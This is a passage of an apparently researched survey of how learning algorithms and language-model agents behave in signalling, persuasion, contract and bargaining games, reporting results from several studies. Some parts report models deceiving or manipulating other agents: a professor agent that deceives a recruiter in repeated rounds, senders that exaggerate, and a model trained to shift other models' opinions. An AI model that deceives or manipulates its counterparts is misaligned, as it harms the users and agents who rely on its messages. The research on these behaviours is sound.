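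Q-learning is harder to classify. With a single state and no future rewards, it updates only its estimate for the action it just took, so unlike a mean-based learner, it doesn't track what the other actions would have earned. The table shows direct calculations of how receivers that rarely experiment would respond if the sender in the first free-fall example stopped paying after 60 rounds.

| How the receiver estimates each action | Unpaid work before it stops | Value of that work to the sender |
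|---|---|---|
| Total over all rounds (mean-based) | 60 rounds of some effort | 30 |
| Average of its own results with that action | About 20 rounds of full effort | About 20 |
| Moves a tenth of the way to each new result | About 3 rounds of full effort and 7 of some effort | About 6.5 |

The learner that averages its own results works unpaid for fewer rounds than the mean-based one, but exploiting it is more profitable. If the game ended after 80 rounds, just before this learner stopped working, the sender would have averaged about 1/2 per round, compared with 5/12 from the mean-based learner. The receiver would have earned about zero. It would have earned nearly 7 by making some effort in every round, so it isn't a no-regret learner.

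The third learner has a constant step size, like Sreenivas and Larson's receiver, and forgets old payments quickly, so it does little unpaid work after a single long period of good pay. But a sender might instead try many short cycles of paying and stopping. The usual analysis of Q-learning doesn't limit how much the sender could earn this way, because it assumes an environment that doesn't react to the learner.

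A similar caution applies to some of the algorithms that Lin and Chen list as no-regret, including ε-greedy and UCB. ε-greedy usually picks the action with the highest estimated reward and sometimes picks at random, while UCB adds a bonus to the estimates for actions it has rarely tried. Their standard guarantees hold when average rewards don't change. These guarantees are enough for the lower bound, where the sender keeps to one policy, but they don't protect a receiver whose sender changes its policy strategically.

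The natural policy gradient is equivalent to multiplicative weights when the task has a single state and the learner can see what every action would have earned. In that setting, it is therefore no-regret but open to free falls. Ordinary policy gradients with neural networks have no general guarantee of low regret or low swap regret against a changing sender. The bounds also assume that the receiver's actions don't affect later states, so they don't cover games like Sreenivas and Larson's grid, whatever algorithm the receiver uses.

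### When the sender is learning too

All these exploits require a sender that plans ahead, and most also require it to know the game and when it will end. A sender that is also learning has to infer the receiver's preferences from its choices, which may be mistakes or experiments. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) studies a sender that pays a learning receiver to choose particular actions. The sender gradually eliminates poor options while allowing for the possibility that the receiver was only exploring.

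The sender's regret grows as the number of rounds to the power of 2/3, so cutting its average shortfall per round to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. In a simpler setting from earlier research, Liu and Ratliff reduce the exponent from 11/12 to 1/2, so the same improvement takes about 100 times as many rounds, rather than the trillion times as many under the older bound.

These results concern how quickly a sender learns to pay well, and don't show whether it would also learn to exploit the receiver. A simple bandit learner, such as Sreenivas and Larson's sender, probably wouldn't discover a free fall except by accident, because it estimates what each offer earns on its own, while the profit from paying nothing depends on having paid generously before. A sender that learns over whole games could discover it, much as the agents in the previous section learned to extort. Guruganesh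 and colleagues list how two learners affect each other's earnings as an open question.

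## Do language-model agents respond to contracts and signals in the same way?

The learners in earlier sections started with no habits and changed their behaviour over thousands of rounds of reward. A language model has already been trained on text and as a helpful assistant, and it usually doesn't change between games. Within a game, it adapts only to its instructions and the conversation so far, so we can learn little about it from guarantees based on regret. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes a tension between models' trained habit of helping and the demands of competition, which makes them especially sensitive to prompts and to what other agents do.

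All the experiments below used points or imaginary money. They show how models play when a prompt sets them a goal, and models may act differently with an owner's real savings. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, now have successors.

### Cheap talk: the truth plus a constant

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the sender's role in the standard cheap-talk game, with an upward bias b and no payments. Each model saw the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and sent one message. The researchers used 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt, and collected 39,569 messages.

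The models hardly ever used the coarse intervals that theory predicts. They reported the state plus their own bias, so a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.50 would typically report 0.62. The table shows how much the messages reveal, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.

| Bias b | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
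|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

It made almost no difference whether the prompt told the model to maximise its payoff or stressed honesty.

Whether this counts as honesty depends on the receiver. In this experiment, the receiver was a statistical procedure that had been given many messages along with the true states, so it could subtract the bias, and the sender gained nothing by exaggerating. A receiver that took the number at face value would be manipulated into choosing exactly the action the sender wanted.

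The models' habit also earned them a higher reward against the statistical receiver than the equilibrium would have. At a bias of 0.12, a sender that reveals everything loses 0.014 on average, while one that reveals only which of the two intervals contains the state loses 0.050. In a longer game, a sender could respond to the subtraction by exaggerating more. The experiment can't show whether these models would do so, because they sent single messages and never saw the receiver's action.

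Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when prompted. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals it has and counted how often they named a correct one. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 per cent of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 managed 20 to 64 per cent, and the four models without step-by-step reasoning almost never did. (The original analysis missed this split because it read "Interval 7" as the number 7.)

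The models could have calculated that or remembered it, since the formula is in textbooks. To find out which, the researchers gave them a false hint, a number of intervals too high for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2 per cent, and mostly followed the hint.

### Persuasion under a known policy

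In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had two language models play the letter game with real letters. The professor reads a description of the student and writes a letter, and the recruiter reads the letter and decides whether to hire. The payoffs are the same as before, with L = 1 and no payments.

The models' weights stay fixed. Each agent's strategy is a set of instructions in its prompt for how to write or read, such as what tone to adopt or how much detail to include. In every iteration, a language model searches for instructions that would do better against the other agent's current mix of strategies, and the program adds them to the pool. To imitate commitment, Li and colleagues copied the key parts of the professor's instructions into the recruiter's prompt, so the recruiter had access to the policy behind the letters.

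The agents came fairly close to the theory. In the version closest to the original game, another model scored each letter and reduced it to "recommend" or "don't recommend". After ten iterations, the agents could still gain only about 0.1 by switching to their best responses, compared with the 0.67 per student that the professor's best committed rule earns. This small remaining gain alone doesn't prove that the professor was near the optimum, because two agents that babble also have nothing to gain by changing on their own. But the professor had learned to describe strong students accurately and to praise some weak ones, as the best rule requires. Performance was only slightly worse when the recruiter read the full letters.

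Removing the commitment had little effect on how often the professor praised weak students, but removing the obedience constraint had a large one. Both results fit earlier sections. A sender with a long record has less need of commitment, and the constraints were also decisive for Lin and colleagues' neural networks.

Li and colleagues had expected honesty training to keep the professor from concealing information, so they added a step that pushed it to do so. The step was largely unnecessary. They also tried a version of Llama without the usual safety training. Its rate of honesty about strong students was steadier during the search but didn't always reach 100 per cent, and any shortfall hurts both the professor and the recruiter. That is only one small model, though, and it may differ from the others in more than its safety training.

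When the same recruiter stayed for five rounds and could see the history, the professor started out mostly honest, then found that it gained from deception, and then deceived less after the recruiter began ignoring the letters. A recruiter that can ignore letters has some bargaining power. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin and colleagues tested this idea with language models in 87 settings and found that long-term persuasion gave results consistent with those of long-term bargaining. They first screened five models on 62 settings with known answers and kept only the two that passed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The experiment therefore shows how models that already agree with the theory behave, but not how common such models are.

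### Receivers that words can move

The professor's limit of 2/3 assumes that the recruiter's beliefs, averaged across all the letters, match the original odds. A language model's beliefs may not meet this condition. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats wording as a tool separate from the signalling policy. A phrase that describes the sender or the message can shift the receiver's beliefs even when the policy stays the same.

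Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured how far language models can shift each other's opinions. The sender argues for a claim, and the receiver rates its opinion from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They tested seven senders on 475 cases, with the small model Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver. DeepSeek-R1 shifted the receiver's opinion by 0.23 points with a single message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. The three-round shifts were 1.04 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B.

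The choice of receiver mattered even more for single messages. DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 and Mistral-7B by 1.48. So a sender may gain more by choosing a receiver that is easier to persuade than by improving its arguments.

Cheng and You base their framework on committed signalling, but their senders write freely after seeing the case and aren't bound by a known policy. Cheng and You also don't calculate the most a sender could achieve against these receivers, so the scores rank the senders without showing how close any came to the optimum.

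Language models also become more persuasive with training. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train the very small model Llama-3.2-3B against a fixed receiver, and its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also improved against Mistral-7B, which was not used in training, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67. At least part of what it learned therefore worked on more than one receiver, unlike the arbitrary codes that some professors and recruiters developed together.

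### Contracts that the models write themselves

*CoopEval* is a much broader test, in which language models can pay each other. It covers six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma;
- a public-goods game, where three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot;
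- the Traveller's Dilemma, where two sellers keep undercutting each other's price;
- a trust game, where one player invests and the other can keep all the returns.

The instructions told each model to earn as many points as it could. Every combination of models played three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

Without added mechanisms, the newer models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The researchers then added four kinds of mechanism. In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replace the others.

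| Mechanism | How it works | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One game with no additions | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, detailed | New partners each round, with records of their past games and of their past partners' games | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, simple | New partners each round, with records of their own past games only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
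| Repetition | The same partners each round, who remember the last three rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | Players may let a mediator choose for them, under a rule they all know | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four kinds of mechanism can support full cooperation. Contracts worked best in the mixed population because, once a good one is in force, each player only has to see that cooperating now brings a higher reward. Under mediation, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand their decision to the mediator even when it was in their interest. The advantage of contracts disappeared as weaker models became rarer.

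Each model first proposes a contract, which is a set of payments that must add up to zero across the players. The models then vote for any proposals they approve of, and the one with the most votes wins. Each player decides whether to accept the winning contract before choosing its action. It is still an equilibrium for everybody to reject the contract and defect, whereas in the single-proposer design that Christoffersen and colleagues analysed, every equilibrium gives the highest total reward.

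In the public-goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, no matter what the other players did, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma 81 per cent did. The trust game was harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a contract that supported cooperation 83 per cent of the time, while the other models did so only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and all the players accepted the winning contract even more often.

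The language models wrote whole contracts without practice, whereas Christoffersen and colleagues' learners chose only the payment amounts. But the language models' games involved a single decision with at most four options, so a contract could list every outcome. That would be impossible in Cleanup or Harvest, where someone has to work out which behaviour to pay for.

### Who gained from the contracts?

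The total can be high even when some players do poorly. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.83, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Payments between the players must account for some of these differences.

The most surprising result is Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 0.85 points in the public-goods game, because any player can secure at least 1 point by refusing every contract and contributing nothing. On average, the model accepted terms that violated its participation constraint. *CoopEval* describes it as sometimes too nice under contracts. The average is very uncertain, with a margin of 0.62, so one or two lopsided contracts could explain it. A reward learner that kept losing this way would eventually learn to refuse, but a language model with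 fixed weights could keep accepting the same bad contract unless it kept a record of earlier ones.

The problem largely disappeared in the simulation as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which sometimes defected, became rarer. But a user whose agent met one of these models before then could still be harmed by a defection.

### Refusing an offer

In the ultimatum game, language models sometimes refuse the proposer's offer, as people do. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports results averaged over many pairings of models, which usually exchanged two or three messages before settling. Only the language of the prompt differs between the rows.

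| Language | Average opening offer | Accepted | Responder's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43 | 92% | 37 |
| Hindi | 46 | 84% | 38 |
| Gujarati | 45 | 75% | 31 |
| Punjabi | 41 | 69% | 27 |

The opening offers were similar in all four languages, but the failure rate was almost four times as high in Punjabi as in English, so these models' refusals depend on more than the size of the offer. Neither selfishness nor a dislike of inequality explains the difference, because the language doesn't change the amounts at stake. Some of the failures may be misunderstandings, since models generally have much less Punjabi than English in their training data.

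These averages don't show how often models refuse low offers in particular. To measure that, an experimenter has to vary the offer and find the lowest one that a model accepts more than half the time. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with sums of 2 to 10 units and 100 repetitions of each case. If the lowest acceptable share is s, the k in the fairness penalty described earlier is

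k = s / (1 − 2s)

so a model that switches at 20 per cent has a k of 1/3.

### Do stronger models take more?

When models negotiate a price, the buyer's payment to the seller determines how they split the surplus. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini in a supply chain. The product costs 30 to make, and the buyer can resell it at a retail price of 60 or 120, so the two sides have 30 or 90 to divide. Each model was tested in 240 negotiations at each retail price.

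The buyer's average share of the surplus rose from 40 per cent at the lower retail price to 53 per cent at the higher one. GPT-5.2 divided the money in similar proportions both times, while the smaller models, especially GPT-4o-mini, shifted towards the buyer. The study suggests that a stable percentage points to a habit from training, because a rational agent would negotiate harder when more money was at stake. That inference is weak, because both sides would have more at stake, and two rational bargainers could easily divide 90 in the same proportions as 30. The smaller models' behaviour is harder to justify. They may have judged prices partly against the cost of 30, which would leave more of any extra profit with the buyer.

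*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) studies a harder version in which each side knows only its own limit price. As buyers, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, whether the buyer's limit was low or high. The stronger models' results also varied less, with o3 capturing 44 to 50 per cent of the surplus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42 to 48 per cent, depending on the buyer's limit. DeepSeek-V3's share as a seller fell from 55 per cent on the cheapest items to 45 per cent on the most expensive.

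Stronger models tend to get better deals, but the advantage in these price negotiations is modest. Even the best buyer got no more than about half of the surplus. A model that haggles can respond to a bad price with a counteroffer, which Sreenivas and Larson's receiver could not do.
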